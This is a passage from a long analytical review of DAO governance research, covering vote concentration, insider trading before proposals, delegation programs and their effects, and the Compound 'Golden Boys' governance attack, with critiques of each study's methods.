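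Single-holder delegates and community delegates also voted alike, disagreeing on only three Compound proposals and one Uniswap proposal. This agreement doesn't show that delegates agreed with the holders who never voted or delegated, and small delegates may have copied large ones whose votes they could already see.

Buttery Money's *Pivotality*, an undated analysis of 60 DAOs with large treasuries, found more disagreement than Fritsch and colleagues did. It removed the top 5% of voters by voting power from up to 100 recent proposals in each DAO and recounted the votes. The result changed in 27% of proposals at Decentraland, 21% at Curve, 16% at Uniswap, 6% at Lido and 4% at ENS. It changed in about a tenth or more of proposals at 16 of the DAOs. The analysis includes Snapshot polls, while Fritsch and colleagues used only binding votes. Early polls probably contain more disputes.

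Buttery Money gives full counts for three votes in which the result changed. The shares in the table are calculated from those counts.

| Proposal | Votes cast by the top 5% | In favor, all voters | In favor, without the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentraland: set a term length for committee members | 99.8% | 11% | 55% |
| Curve: give rewards to a pool for a new digital currency | 93% | 8% | 55% |
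| Radicle: give tokens left over from a sale to its buyers | 55% | 39% | 64% |

At Decentraland, so few votes remain after the recount that the new majority represents about 0.1% of the votes cast. Large voters overruled the others, but the alternative outcome is hard to call more representative.

At Curve, the large voters may have protected the DAO. Buttery Money looked at 16 forum accounts that strongly supported the proposal and found that almost all were created within two days of the forum post, which suggests an organized campaign. At Radicle, the two sides probably had opposing financial interests. Buyers in the sale would have received free tokens, and many of the smaller voters were probably buyers, though the counts don't show this. Large holders had a reason to oppose the giveaway because it would have reduced their share of the supply.

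### Powerful voters who rarely vote

In Decentraland, voting power comes from owning land, names and a token called MANA. Peña-Calvin and colleagues estimated each person's power as the median across all their votes and found that 15 of 8,272 voters had more than half of the total. There was almost no correlation (0.044) between a person's voting power and the number of times they voted, and some of the most frequent voters had very little power. This differs from the finding at Compound and Uniswap that larger delegates vote more often.

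Peña-Calvin and colleagues suggest that powerful voters were satisfied with the results or thought most decisions too minor to bother with. The proposals mostly concerned everyday matters, such as grants, offensive names and virtual clothing. They also note that anyone can follow the count on Snapshot, so a powerful voter can wait until the last minute and vote only if needed. They did not analyze when people voted, so they could not tell whether powerful voters were satisfied or waiting strategically.

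About a fifth of the proposals (505) were to add a location to Decentraland's list of "points of interest" or remove one. Goldberg and Schär (2022), in *Metaverse Governance*, explain that land near such places attracts more visitors, and warn that concentrated voting power could let some people profit at the expense of others. A landowner could therefore gain from a vote that hardly matters to anyone else. Peña-Calvin and colleagues did not compare votes with land ownership, which would be one way to test whether this happened.

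### People who vote on their own projects

Developers and founders have interests in a project beyond the value of their tokens. In *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues studied how they vote. They counted as a contributor anyone who owned a project's internet name, administered its Snapshot page or created its smart contracts. They matched the contributors' addresses with votes on 35,124 Snapshot proposals in 872 DAOs from November 2020 to December 2022.

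Contributors had little influence in most DAOs, and their median share of the votes was 4.26%. But in 66 DAOs (7.5%) they had more than half of the votes on average, and in nine they were the only voters. These figures include people who voted in one DAO but contributed only to another project in the data, so the figures overstate how often a project's own team had a majority.

A stricter test counted only contributors voting on their own project. A proposal counted as a "self-decision" if contributors on the winning side had more votes than all the other supporters of that option and more than the runner-up. This happened in 2,100 proposals (6%) and at least once in 178 DAOs (20.4%).

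Even then, the contributors did not necessarily change the result. Suppose they cast 40 votes for a proposal, other members cast 35 for it and opponents cast 25 against. The proposal counts as a self-decision, but it would still pass by 35 to 25 without the contributors. In a vote with two options, a self-decision shows only that the contributors could have reversed the result by switching sides together.

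Kitzler and colleagues regard their count of contributors as a minimum, since they missed team members who used other addresses. Because contributors know the project well, they may vote the way other members want. The study doesn't measure whether contributors' decisions were good or bad for anyone else.

They then looked for signs that people acquire tokens to win a vote. For 8,116 proposals, they recalculated the result for each of the previous 100 days, assuming the same people made the same choices with the tokens they held that day. The leading option changed at least once in 1,202 proposals (14.8%), and changes became more frequent as the vote approached. Contributors took part in 728 of these votes.

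This part of the study is about token owners, because almost all of the voting power came from tokens the voters held themselves. Kitzler and colleagues say the pattern needs more research to explain it. A change in voting power may mean that someone bought tokens to influence the vote, but it can also happen when a voter moves tokens between their own addresses, or when an ordinary buyer later decides to vote.

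### Trading before a proposal

Large holders could also profit from governance without changing the outcome of a vote, by trading before others learn about a proposal. Cong and colleagues tested for this by combining voting records with token transfers and prices.

Cong and colleagues found that an average of 6.3% of circulating tokens took part in each vote, and that the top tenth of voters cast 76.2% of the votes. They conclude that voting power is more concentrated in DAOs than in companies, since the largest DAO voter has 37.5% of the voting power on average, compared with 26% for a company's largest shareholder. But the DAO figure is a share of votes cast, while the company figure is a share of all voting rights. At 6.3% turnout, 37.5% of the votes cast is only about 2.4% of the circulating tokens.

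Bena objects to treating concentration as a failure. In countries such as Canada, Denmark and Italy, most companies have a single owner, partly because many owners find it hard to reach decisions together. Ownership of many DAOs is fairly dispersed by comparison. Bena also points out that the data cover only off-chain votes, so they may miss the most important decisions.

Cong and colleagues looked for unusual trading by comparing trading in the month before each proposal appeared with trading two to three months before it. Total trading volume rose 16.8%. It rose 52.5% among the top tenth of voters and 59.2% among proposal managers, although the estimate for managers is imprecise.

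The two groups seemed to trade for different reasons. Top voters bought more tokens before proposals whether the token's price later rose or fell, which is consistent with buying votes. Proposal managers bought more beforehand only when the price later rose, which suggests that they knew something other traders did not.

Cong and colleagues then compared trades that the same person made in the same DAO and quarter. After adjusting for the overall market, proposal managers' trades in the 30 days before a proposal earned 9.5 percentage points more over the next 15 days than their trades in the 30 days after it. Top voters had no such advantage. The managers' gains were largest in small DAOs with little public discussion.

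| Proposal managers' trades | Extra return before a proposal (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All DAOs | 9.5 |
| DAOs without a forum | 15.8 |
| DAOs with a forum | 3.6 |
| Smallest quarter of DAOs | 18.5 |
| Largest quarter of DAOs | 0.2, not significant |
| Proposals that didn't use delegation | 9.7 |
| Proposals that used delegation | -1.2, not significant |

The comparison is weaker evidence of insider trading than it looks. If a token is bought 25 days before a proposal, the 15-day return period ends 10 days before anyone can vote, so the proposal can't explain that return unless the news had already leaked. Managers also choose when to publish proposals, and may do so when the price is rising anyway. In a small DAO, their own purchases may push up the price. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that their data may include people moving tokens between their own wallets, which isn't trading.

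Cong and colleagues studied voters' trading in cTokens, which people receive when they deposit money at Compound. cTokens earn interest but carry no votes, so nobody buys them to influence a result. Voters' transactions in the cTokens that a proposal would affect rose about 6.5 times roughly six days before the proposal's forum discussion began. This suggests that voters knew about proposals in advance, but the researchers lacked the price data to check whether the voters made money.

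They also tested whether DAOs with more abnormal trading before proposals suffered more in a crisis, measured by total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of deposits in a service. They compared the quarter of DAOs with the most abnormal trading to the quarter with the least. TVL fell about 17% more in the first group after the Terra-Luna digital currencies collapsed in May 2022, and about 36% more after the exchange FTX failed that November. The paper reports these differences as 18.9% and 44.6%, but those are estimates from a regression on logarithms, not exact percentages. Its introduction gives 4.6% for FTX, which seems to be a misprint.

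Tokens that attract heavy trading before proposals may be more speculative, so their services would lose more deposits in any crash. Bena adds that FTX was a conventional company that failed to keep its customers' money safe, so its collapse is weak evidence about DAO governance. A better test would be an event like the 2021 attack on True Seigniorage Dollar, in which someone bought a third of the voting power and created 11.8 billion tokens for themselves.

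If the trading profits are real, the people who earned them were mostly project insiders, not delegates. The profits disappeared where proposals used delegation, which Cong and colleagues attribute to delegates being accountable to the people who chose them. However, these DAOs did not adopt delegation at random, and those that use it may also be larger or better run. Bena considers insider profits a minor concern in well-managed DAOs, and argues that buyers who can see all transactions may already pay less for tokens where insiders have an advantage.

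### Whales against small holders

Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, model a whale who can profit from a proposal that hurts everyone else. Such a proposal might move treasury money into a product that the whale controls, as critics said of Compound's 2024 treasury vote. In the model, small holders all oppose the proposal, so the whale needs half of the tokens to pass it. Each additional token costs more because the whale's buying pushes up the price.

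The whale supports the proposal only if the private benefit exceeds the losses. If $y$ is the whale's share of all tokens in percent and is below 50, a simplified version of the condition is

$$B > L\,y + c\,(50 - y)^2$$

Here $B$ is the private benefit, $L$ is the loss on each percent of the tokens that the whale already owns, and $c$ sets how quickly buying gets more expensive. The full model also includes the cost of selling the tokens afterward.

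Suppose a DAO's tokens are worth $1 million and the proposal would destroy 10% of their value, so that $L$ is $1,000. Let $c$ be $20.

| Whale's share of tokens | Loss on own tokens | Cost of buying enough votes | Private benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $32,000 | $42,000 |
| 25% | $25,000 | $12,500 | $37,500 |
| 40% | $40,000 | $2,000 | $42,000 |
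| 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

The danger is greatest when the whale has a medium-sized stake. A small holder has to buy too many tokens, while a very large one loses too much if the project suffers. Han and colleagues therefore predict that growth falls as ownership becomes more concentrated, but recovers somewhat when one holder owns nearly all the tokens.

They tested this with weekly data from Snapshot on 570 DAOs between July 2020 and September 2024. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each voter's share of the votes. It is 0.25 if four people have equal shares and 1 if one person casts every vote. The index averaged 0.32, and the top three voters cast about two thirds of the votes.

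DAOs had slower growth in total value locked (TVL) in the weeks after their votes became more concentrated. Han and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration (0.27) went with 3.9 percentage points less growth per week, but this figure omits the term in their equation that weakens the effect at high concentration. With that term included, the same increase from an average DAO's concentration goes with about 1.2 points less growth per week. The relationship turns positive at a concentration of 0.67.

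The direction of cause is uncertain, because small holders may stop voting when a service declines, which makes the remaining votes more concentrated. Han and colleagues therefore used airdrops, which spread free tokens among many people, as a source of change in concentration. Among the DAOs they studied, 138 had airdrops, and the concentration index of those DAOs fell by about 0.07 afterward. They again found a negative effect at low concentration when they used only the concentration predicted from airdrops, project size and token price.

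But airdrops also advertise a project and attract users directly, so growth after one may have nothing to do with voting power. The revised equation gives a very different turning point, about 0.17, which is below the average index. Taken literally, this means more concentration would help growth in the average DAO. Han and colleagues describe the results as similar, but the two versions agree only for DAOs where votes are already fairly dispersed.

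Their results on locking tokens are even harder to interpret. The model predicts that whales will do less harm if they can't sell soon after a vote. DAOs that required voters to lock their tokens had weekly TVL growth 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. The effect can't be permanent, because even the lower figure, sustained for a year, would make deposits about 17 times larger than they would otherwise have been. Locked tokens may also count as deposits, which would raise TVL automatically. That can't explain why user growth was also 3.5 to 5.7 points higher, but projects may introduce locking when they launch other attractive features.

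Han and colleagues' study doesn't show whether owners or delegates cause the harm, because it uses votes cast as a stand-in for ownership, and many of those votes may have been delegated by other people. The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* reports that the most active voters in the European Central Bank's research were mostly delegates.

The difference matters in the model because owners lose money from the damage they cause, while delegates may not. In the example, a whale who owns 25% of the tokens needs a private benefit of $37,500 to support the harmful proposal. A delegate with 25% of the votes but no tokens needs only $12,500, the cost of buying the remaining votes. In systems like Compound's, delegators could take their votes back only for later proposals.

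## Natural and field experiments: what changes turnout and delegation

Voting records show who votes and who receives delegated votes, but they rarely show why. Some researchers have therefore studied what happened after a DAO made a change, such as opening a website for choosing delegates or paying people who took part. Many use difference-in-differences, which compares how much an outcome changed in a group affected by an event with how much it changed over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

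Suppose the share of delegated tokens rises from 10% to 16% in a DAO that opens such a website, and from 12% to 14% in a DAO that doesn't. The share rises by 6 percentage points in the first DAO and 2 in the second, so the estimated effect of the website is 4 points. If the first DAO also gave away free tokens that month, the 4 points would include the effect of the giveaway.

### Websites for choosing a delegate

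The broadest study, Stanford University's *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024), covers 18 DAOs on Ethereum with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders had delegated 17% of voting tokens. BlockEden.xyz gives 17% as average turnout without citing a source. That figure may come from this study, although delegating a token is not the same as voting with it.

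In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, a shorter article about the same study, Hall adds that delegates voted on only 33% of proposals on average between January 2021 and December 2023. He counts any address that received tokens from at least one other address as a delegate. A holder who picked a delegate at random would therefore have had their tokens voted on about a third of proposals. Holders did somewhat better because delegates who voted more often received more tokens.

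Medium-small holders delegated most often, which makes sense if large holders prefer to vote for themselves and the smallest holders have too little at stake to vote or delegate.

Hall and Miyazaki used difference-in-differences to study delegation hubs, websites that make it easy to find a delegate and assign votes. They found that delegation and voting both increased after DAOs opened a hub. Hall calls the increase in participation substantial but gives no figure. a16z crypto's *Liquid democracy in the wild*, a summary of a talk by Hall, describes hubs as increasing delegation, which in turn increases voting.

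The main weakness is that each DAO decides when to open a hub. One that opens a hub is probably also trying to increase participation in other ways, such as recruiting delegates or publicizing votes, and the estimated effect of the hub would include the effects of those efforts. The rise in voting is also hard to attribute to delegation alone, since a hub may remind people to delegate to themselves and then vote.

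The study also found that addresses that had voted more often in the past were more likely to delegate. Some delegation therefore seems to replace votes that people would have cast themselves, as Pahari and colleagues assume, instead of adding votes from people who never took part. If a regular voter chooses a typical delegate, who skips two thirds of the proposals, that voter's tokens may be used less often. Voting increased after hubs opened, which suggests that this loss was smaller than the gain from other holders, but only in DAOs that had built a hub.

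### Paying people to take part

In *What Kinds of Incentives Encourage Participation in Democracy?*, Hall and Oak studied an attempt to encourage participation with money. Optimism, a blockchain that makes Ethereum transactions cheaper, gave tokens worth roughly $28 million to more than 300,000 active participants in its governance, an average of at most about $93 each. By comparison, the small holder in the earlier example expected to gain $0.00005 from a vote that cost $10 in time and fees.

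If $R$ is the reward a holder expects for taking part, the condition for voting becomes

$$p \times B + R > C$$

The reward doesn't depend on whether the vote is pivotal, so it can motivate people whose votes will almost certainly change nothing. It would work equally well for someone who delegated carelessly and someone who compared candidates.

In *The Effects of Retroactive Rewards on Participating in Online Governance*, Hall and Oak followed 1.2 million addresses and compared those that received tokens with those that did not, controlling for each address's past behavior. They report that rewarded addresses delegated more, and more often delegated to others. The effect was larger for smaller holders, and the rewards also drew in new participants. They conclude that money can raise participation "at least temporarily".

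Optimism chose recipients for being active, not at random, and two addresses with the same past behavior may still differ in how interested their owners are in Optimism. The gift was also part of a series of rewards, so some recipients may have delegated to qualify for the next one, and one person may have done so from many addresses. These problems don't cast doubt on the effect on addresses' behavior, but they leave it unclear how many people became interested in governance.

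Hall advises the research team of a16z crypto, the blockchain arm of a venture capital firm that is among the largest voters at Uniswap and Compound. Oak was a research intern there in the summer of 2023, and the firm has invested in Optimism, as Hall and Oak disclose.

### Oak's voter experiments

Random assignment would avoid the selection problem. Eliza Oak, a political scientist then at Yale, planned such an experiment for early 2024 with members of the Snapshot team. In *Proposal for Research Collaboration*, Oak, Mosquera and Fabien write that Snapshot would thank some of a proposal's voters with a message and tokens to claim. The other voters would get neither. The researchers would compare how many people in each group voted on the next proposal.

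To stop people from splitting their tokens over several addresses to get more chances, the plan gave voters with more tokens a proportionally higher chance of being selected. This would bias the comparison between rewarded and unrewarded voters if large holders were already more likely to vote again. Suppose 1,000 people vote, half of them large holders, of whom 60% would vote next time, and half small holders, of whom 40% would. If 200 people get the reward and large holders are three times as likely to be chosen, 55% of the rewarded group would vote next time, compared with 49% of the others, even if the reward had no effect. The researchers could correct for this by comparing people with similar holdings, but the plan mentions only the simple difference in turnout.

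The design also combines thanks and money, so it can't show which works. Because everyone in it has already voted once, it tests whether people keep voting, not whether a DAO can persuade inactive holders to start.

Oak, by then at the blockchain company Base, presented a multi-stage voter mobilization experiment on May 3, 2026, at a conference at Stanford Law School. The title of her talk referred to evidence on what drives participation in digital governance. It is unclear whether the experiment was based on the Snapshot plan. At the same conference, Philipp Reineke of Stanford gave a talk called "Shadow Centralization", also on voter participation. Neither appears to have published results.

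### MakerDAO's turnout rose, or fell

MakerDAO, since renamed Sky, lends out DAI, a digital currency meant to stay worth one US dollar. Holders of MKR, MakerDAO's governance token, delegate by locking their tokens in a delegate's contract, and they can withdraw them at any time.

*Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?* (Fan, Shu and Xie, 2025) compares weekly voting before and after MakerDAO introduced a paid delegation program in October 2021. Average turnout rose from 4.5% to 10% of circulating MKR. The largest voter's share of the votes cast fell from 48% to 26%, and the top three voters' share fell from 80% to 57%. Delegation therefore seems to have both increased turnout and spread out power.

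But Fan and colleagues had no comparison group for this part of their study, so anything else that changed at MakerDAO or in the market after 2021 could have contributed. Delegates' pay started at the same time as the program, so the figures can't separate the effect of being able to delegate from the effect of paying delegates to vote.

Liu, Lu and Lu (2025) did use a comparison group in *The Impact of Delegation Mechanism on Governance Participation in DAOs*. They compared MakerDAO with Lido, a service for earning interest on locked Ethereum tokens, using difference-in-differences. They reached the opposite conclusion, that delegation reduced users' participation, though the way a DAO distributed power and divided up tasks could soften the effect.

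Both results could be right if one is about tokens and the other is about people. Suppose a DAO has 100,000 tokens and 80 holders vote with 50 tokens each, so turnout is 4%. The DAO then introduces delegation. Fifty of these voters delegate to five people who own no tokens, and 200 holders with 30 tokens each, who had never voted, delegate to the same five people.

| | Before delegation | After delegation |
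|---|---|---|
| People who cast a vote | 80 | 35 |
| Tokens voted | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Turnout as a share of total supply | 4% | 10% |
| Holders who vote or have a delegate who votes | 80 | 280 |

The number of voters falls sharply here, while turnout measured in tokens more than doubles. Hall and Miyazaki's finding that active voters are the most likely to delegate makes delegation a more plausible explanation, because the number of voters would fall if these people stopped voting themselves.

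The choice of Lido as the comparison is another possible reason for the disagreement. Its on-chain votes drew only a handful of voters, so it was very different from MakerDAO. If participation was rising for reasons specific to Lido, a stable number of voters at MakerDAO would look like a decline.

### What receiving votes does to delegates

Decentraland, the virtual world, also introduced delegation after its members had been voting for some time. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Engagement Yet Undermined Decentralization*, studied how people's behavior changed once others delegated to them.

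People who receive delegations are unusual to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. Fang and colleagues instead matched users who had just received delegated votes with similar users who would receive them only later, so both groups consisted of people whom others would eventually trust with their votes.

After receiving delegations, people voted more, contributed more to the platform, sided with the majority more often, and became more responsive to funding proposals. Fang and colleagues attribute the changes to discipline, meaning that delegates behave more carefully when others rely on them, and warn that conformity could undermine decentralization. The effects varied in strength with the number of votes received and how long the delegate had been active.

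Holders choose when to delegate, and they may pick someone who is just becoming more active, perhaps after a well-received forum post. That person might have voted more even without the delegation, and the study's design can't fully rule this out.

If the majority means the option with the most voting power, a delegate can also join it without changing how they vote. Suppose a delegate with 5 votes supports an option that loses by 105 to 110. With 20 more votes delegated to them, the same option would win by 125 to 110, and they would count as having voted with the majority. Results at Decentraland are usually so lopsided that this could explain only a small part of the change.

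A delegate who follows the majority adds to the winning margin but rarely changes the result, which would help explain why large delegates at Compound and Uniswap seldom decided outcomes. The delegate's vote also adds little information. Condorcet's argument that majorities are reliable assumes that each voter judges independently, and a delegate who copies others doesn't.

### Do holders reward delegates for voting well?

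Fan and colleagues asked whether MakerDAO's holders gave more votes to delegates who voted in the holders' interest. They studied 280 yes-or-no proposals from October 2021 to October 2023, on which 179 delegates and 790 ordinary holders cast 9,827 votes. Over the two years, holders made 666 new delegations to other people and 483 withdrawals.

To decide which votes were in the holders' interest, the researchers used the price of MKR. The method has three steps:

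1. **Find the day that decided the vote.** This is the day when one side's total reaches half of the expected votes, based on average turnout over the previous month. That side must also gain at least 10% of the expected votes on the day itself.
2. **See how MKR performed that day.** The researchers subtract the part of the price change that the movement of the whole cryptocurrency market would predict.
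3. **Label the proposal.** If the price rose when the "yes" side reached its target, or fell when the "no" side did, the proposal counts as good for holders. Otherwise it counts as bad.

In a November 2021 poll on removing certain fees, for example, the expected turnout was 67,043 MKR. "Yes" votes passed half of that, about 33,522 MKR, on November 3, when they grew by 15.5% of the expected turnout. MKR rose 13.6% more than the market predicted, so the proposal counts as good and a "yes" vote as correct.

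| MKR compared with the market | Side that reached its target | Proposal counts as | Correct vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Yes | Good | Yes |
| Rose | No | Bad | No |
| Fell | Yes | Bad | No |
| Fell | No | Good | Yes |

A vote therefore counts as correct if it backed the leading side on a day when MKR did well, or opposed that side on a day when MKR did badly.

Fan and colleagues measured what happened to each delegate's votes in the 30 days after a day when they voted. The table compares a delegate whose votes that day were all correct with one whose votes were all wrong.

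| Over the next 30 days | Comparing different delegates | Comparing each delegate with their own record |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a net gain in delegated MKR | 4.0 points higher | 4.6 points higher |
| Net number of people delegating | 0.21 higher | 0.20 higher |
| Growth in delegated MKR | 3.8 points higher | 3.2 points higher, not significant |

In the main result, a one-standard-deviation improvement in a delegate's correctness, about 45 percentage points, was associated with 1.5 percentage points more growth in delegated MKR, which is large compared with the average growth of 2%. But this figure seems to come from the only estimate in the table that isn't statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that delegates gain a few more delegators after voting correctly than that their total delegated votes grow. In the six months after MakerDAO reformed its governance in April 2023,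 the estimated effect on growth was almost three times as large.

### What counts as a correct vote

Ben Charoenwong, a finance professor at INSEAD who commented on the study at a conference, doubted its central measure. In *Discussion of "Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?"* (2025), he asks why delegates voted correctly only 44% of the time on average. That is worse than flipping a coin, which is awkward for a study of whether holders reward good judgment.

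Chance alone would give roughly this result. Delegates voted "yes" 82% of the time, and 127 of the 280 proposals (45%) counted as good. Someone who voted "yes" on a random 82% of the proposals would be correct

$$0.82 \times 0.45 + 0.18 \times 0.55 \approx 47\%$$

of the time. Either MakerDAO's delegates knew no more than chance about what was good for holders, or the price on one day is a poor guide to it.

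The second explanation is more likely. A token's price moves for many reasons, and most changes to a lending service's settings are too small to affect it noticeably. MakerDAO also opened new polls every Monday, and delegates voted on 2.7 proposals on an average voting day. If four proposals pass their targets on the same day, all four get the same label, so the method can't distinguish one harmful proposal from three useful ones.

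Charoenwong also suggests that MakerDAO's votes, which set interest rates and the amount of collateral borrowers must provide, resemble a central bank's decisions more than those of a company's shareholders. Requiring more collateral could lower MKR's price on the day by reducing income from loans. The proposal would then be classified as bad under this method, even if it protected holders, who pay for the losses if loans go bad.

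Fan and colleagues tested their labels by repeating the analysis with a two-day window and with other market adjustments, and got similar results. They also had a language model rate the forum posts about each proposal as positive, neutral or negative. The ratings had a correlation of 0.30 with the labels, so the price reaction isn't pure noise. Charoenwong wonders whether the ratings measure ideology as well as value.

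Noise in the labels would normally hide a relationship, not create one, so it can't explain why delegates gained votes after being correct. A rising MKR price might explain it. Most delegates vote with the leading side most of the time, so they are mostly correct when the price rises. The rise may also attract attention and buyers to MakerDAO, and some of the new holders may delegate. Delegates would then gain votes after "correct" days even if nobody had checked how they voted. Fan and colleagues adjust for differences between months, which removes only part of this effect.

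### Expertise and conflicts of interest

Fan and colleagues used the same measure to study which delegates vote correctly. Delegates did better by 4.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of experience with a topic. Delegates who had owned the tokens mentioned in the forum discussion also did better. Experienced delegates tended to vote earlier, although early votes in general were less often correct. This fits the idea that less informed delegates wait to see how others vote.

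Delegates with conflicting investments were 23 to 25 percentage points less likely to vote correctly. One delegate, MonetSupply, disclosed that he owned the tokens of two of MakerDAO's competitors, Aave and Compound, and a holder replied that "incentives always win". The researchers counted a token as conflicting if its price moved sharply in the opposite direction from MKR's on the deciding day.

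The result rests on little data, since only about 60 of the 1,470 votes in the test (4%) involved a conflicting token. It is also partly circular, because MKR's movement on the deciding day determines both whether a token conflicts and whether a vote is correct. If most of the 60 votes fell on days when MKR dropped, delegates who sided with the majority as usual would look conflicted and wrong. The researchers could see only addresses that delegates had made public, so they may also have missed some conflicts.

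Fan and colleagues found that when delegates voted one standard deviation more correctly, MKR's return the following week was 4.1 percentage points higher. (The paper calls this a monthly return, but the data are weekly.) Delegates' pay cost holders about 0.14% of MKR's price in December 2022, so the paper concludes that even a small improvement in voting would be worth the expense.

The comparison assumes that better votes caused the higher returns. Since correctness depends on the price, the finding could mean only that good weeks for MKR tended to follow one another. Ordinary holders' correctness depends on the price in the same way but didn't predict returns, which counts against this explanation. However, the two measures of correctness probably rise and fall together, so they are hard to separate with only 87 weeks of data.

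### Who receives delegated votes at Uniswap

*Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) studied the 84 Uniswap addresses that were among the five largest voters in at least one of 48 votes between September 2020 and April 2022. It tracked each address's voting power daily and tested which factors were associated with receiving more delegated votes. It excluded a16z's own address, which controlled up to 15 million votes.

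Delegates who had assigned 1% more UNI to themselves received about 1.6% fewer votes from others. Bongaerts and colleagues had expected holders to prefer delegates with large stakes of their own, who would lose money from bad decisions. They suggest that holders care more about decentralization than about delegates having a stake.

A simpler explanation is that some of these 84 addresses belong to large owners who delegated their votes to themselves. On average, the addresses had only 444 votes of their own and about 1.4 million from others. Fritsch and colleagues noted that some large owners vote from a separate address, which makes that address look like a popular delegate who owns nothing. The data don't distinguish such an owner from a delegate whom strangers trust.

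Affiliates of a16z received far more votes than other addresses. Bongaerts and colleagues identified them from the firm's own list of delegates, which includes blockchain clubs at Berkeley, Columbia and Stanford and companies such as Gauntlet. They put the difference at 2,689 to 3,548 times as many votes, but the calculation is wrong. The upper figure comes from an estimate of 12.779 on the study's logarithmic scale. Converted back, this gives

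$$e^{12.779} - 1 \approx 354{,}689$$

which they read as a percentage instead of a multiple. The corrected figure is no more believable. On most days most of the addresses had no votes from others, and going from zero to several hundred thousand produces an enormous multiple on a logarithmic scale. The direction of the result is clear, but its size isn't. The same error affects the paper's estimate that people who had made proposals received 59 times as many votes.

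Bongaerts and colleagues interpret the result as "window-dressing". In their view, a16z keeps control of Uniswap while appearing to share it, and holders who want decentralization strengthen the firm by delegating to its affiliates. As evidence, they report that an affiliate voted against a16z only once in eleven on-chain votes that the firm took part in.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The other large voters agreed with a16z about as often, so the affiliates' votes don't show that the firm directed them. More important, a16z lends its own votes to the delegates on its list, and the study counts those votes as coming from "others". The affiliates may have so many votes only because a16z lent them some. According to *Blockchain Governance*, the firm published its list of delegates and its criteria almost immediately after Uniswap members complained that its delegates had decided entire votes.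 Measuring whether ordinary holders favor the affiliates would require subtracting the votes that came from a16z.

Delegates who made proposals also had more votes, particularly if the proposals reached the final, on-chain stage. The number of proposals made no difference. Bongaerts and colleagues see this as a sign that holders reward merit. But in those years an address needed 2.5 million votes to submit an on-chain proposal, so the votes had to come first. The study also includes only addresses that reached the top five, so it would leave out someone who wrote excellent proposals but never attracted many votes.

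### What holders reward

Of the traits linked to receiving more delegated tokens, frequent voting has the broadest support. Delegates who voted more often had more tokens in the 18 DAOs Hall and Miyazaki studied, and Fritsch and colleagues found the same at Compound and Uniswap. But Fang and colleagues found that people at Decentraland voted more after others had delegated to them, so delegation can also increase voting. If the biggest delegates are the most active, their activity may therefore be a result of the votes they received and not the reason they received them.

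The evidence that holders reward a good record is weaker. It comes from two DAOs; in one, the measure of good votes is doubtful, and in the other, only people with many votes could build up the record.

Neither of the two studies that looked at delegates' own stakes found that token holders delegated more to those with larger stakes. At MakerDAO, delegates who owned more MKR voted correctly more often but did not attract more delegations. The researchers could not see any MKR holdings for most delegates, so token holders may have had little to compare.

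MakerDAO's "recognized" delegates disclose their identity and conflicts of interest and appear prominently on the voting site, while "shadow" delegates remain anonymous. Recognized delegates had only 75 of the 263 delegation contracts but received 581 of the 666 new delegations, or 87%. It is hard to say how much of this came from trust, from prominence on the site or from pay, which only recognized delegates could earn and which required them to vote regularly and explain their votes.

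At Uniswap, by contrast, delegates with a readable ENS name received no more votes than anonymous ones after controlling for other differences. An ENS name is a much weaker signal than MakerDAO's disclosures, and anyone can buy one.

If holders choose the delegates they happen to see, the order of a list could decide who gets power. *Fairness in Token Delegation* raises this concern about ranking delegates by votes, and Hall also advises DAOs not to sort their hubs that way. The MakerDAO data are somewhat reassuring. If votes went to delegates in proportion to the votes they already had, large and small delegates would grow at the same rate. Instead, a delegate with one percentage point more of the votes cast grew about 0.9 points less over the next 30 days. Other DAOs may not see the same pattern, because MakerDAO's pay formula favored small delegates and so gave them a reason to recruit.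 Laboratory experiments, in which participants delegated too readily, can't settle the question either, because the computer chose which expert received each vote.

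## Case records: an attack, paid delegates, lower quorums and suspended votes

Statistics on thousands of proposals show what usually happens, but not how any one result came about. A single case shows who bought tokens and when, what the other side knew, and what people agreed on after the count. For example, Compound's Proposal 289 passed, but Compound never carried it out, and a table of vote counts doesn't explain why.

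The well-documented cases are unusual because people write about attacks and crises, and none has a comparison group. They can show how something happens, but not how often.

### The Golden Boys at Compound

In May 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large token holder known as Humpy, asked Compound's voters for 92,000 COMP from the treasury. The group wanted to put the tokens into goldCOMP, an investment product it had designed, and manage them through a multisig, an account whose transactions several people must sign.

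Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, who advised Compound on security, noticed that the proposal's author had received more than 228,000 delegated COMP only days earlier. The delegations came from five wallets that had withdrawn their tokens from the exchange Bybit, Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*. Together with the author's own tokens, they made 325,333 votes, 81% of the 400,000 needed for quorum. Lewellen warned the other delegates, and they voted the proposal down.

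The group tried twice more in July. Compound's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) records the second defeat. The group requested more than five times as much in its third attempt, Proposal 289, and The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) gives the final vote count.

| Proposal submitted | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against |
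|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 92,000 | about 97,000 | about 710,000 |
| July 15 | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,660 |
| July 24 (Proposal 289) | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

The vote counts only partly support Pahari and colleagues' suggestion that opponents expected the third version to fail, because votes against rose again on that attempt. Votes in favor grew more, almost sixfold within two weeks, so the group had either bought most of its tokens between attempts or been holding votes back. In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues at blockful, the team that had found the weakness in ENS, argue that the July 15 proposal was bait to find out how many votes the opponents could gather.

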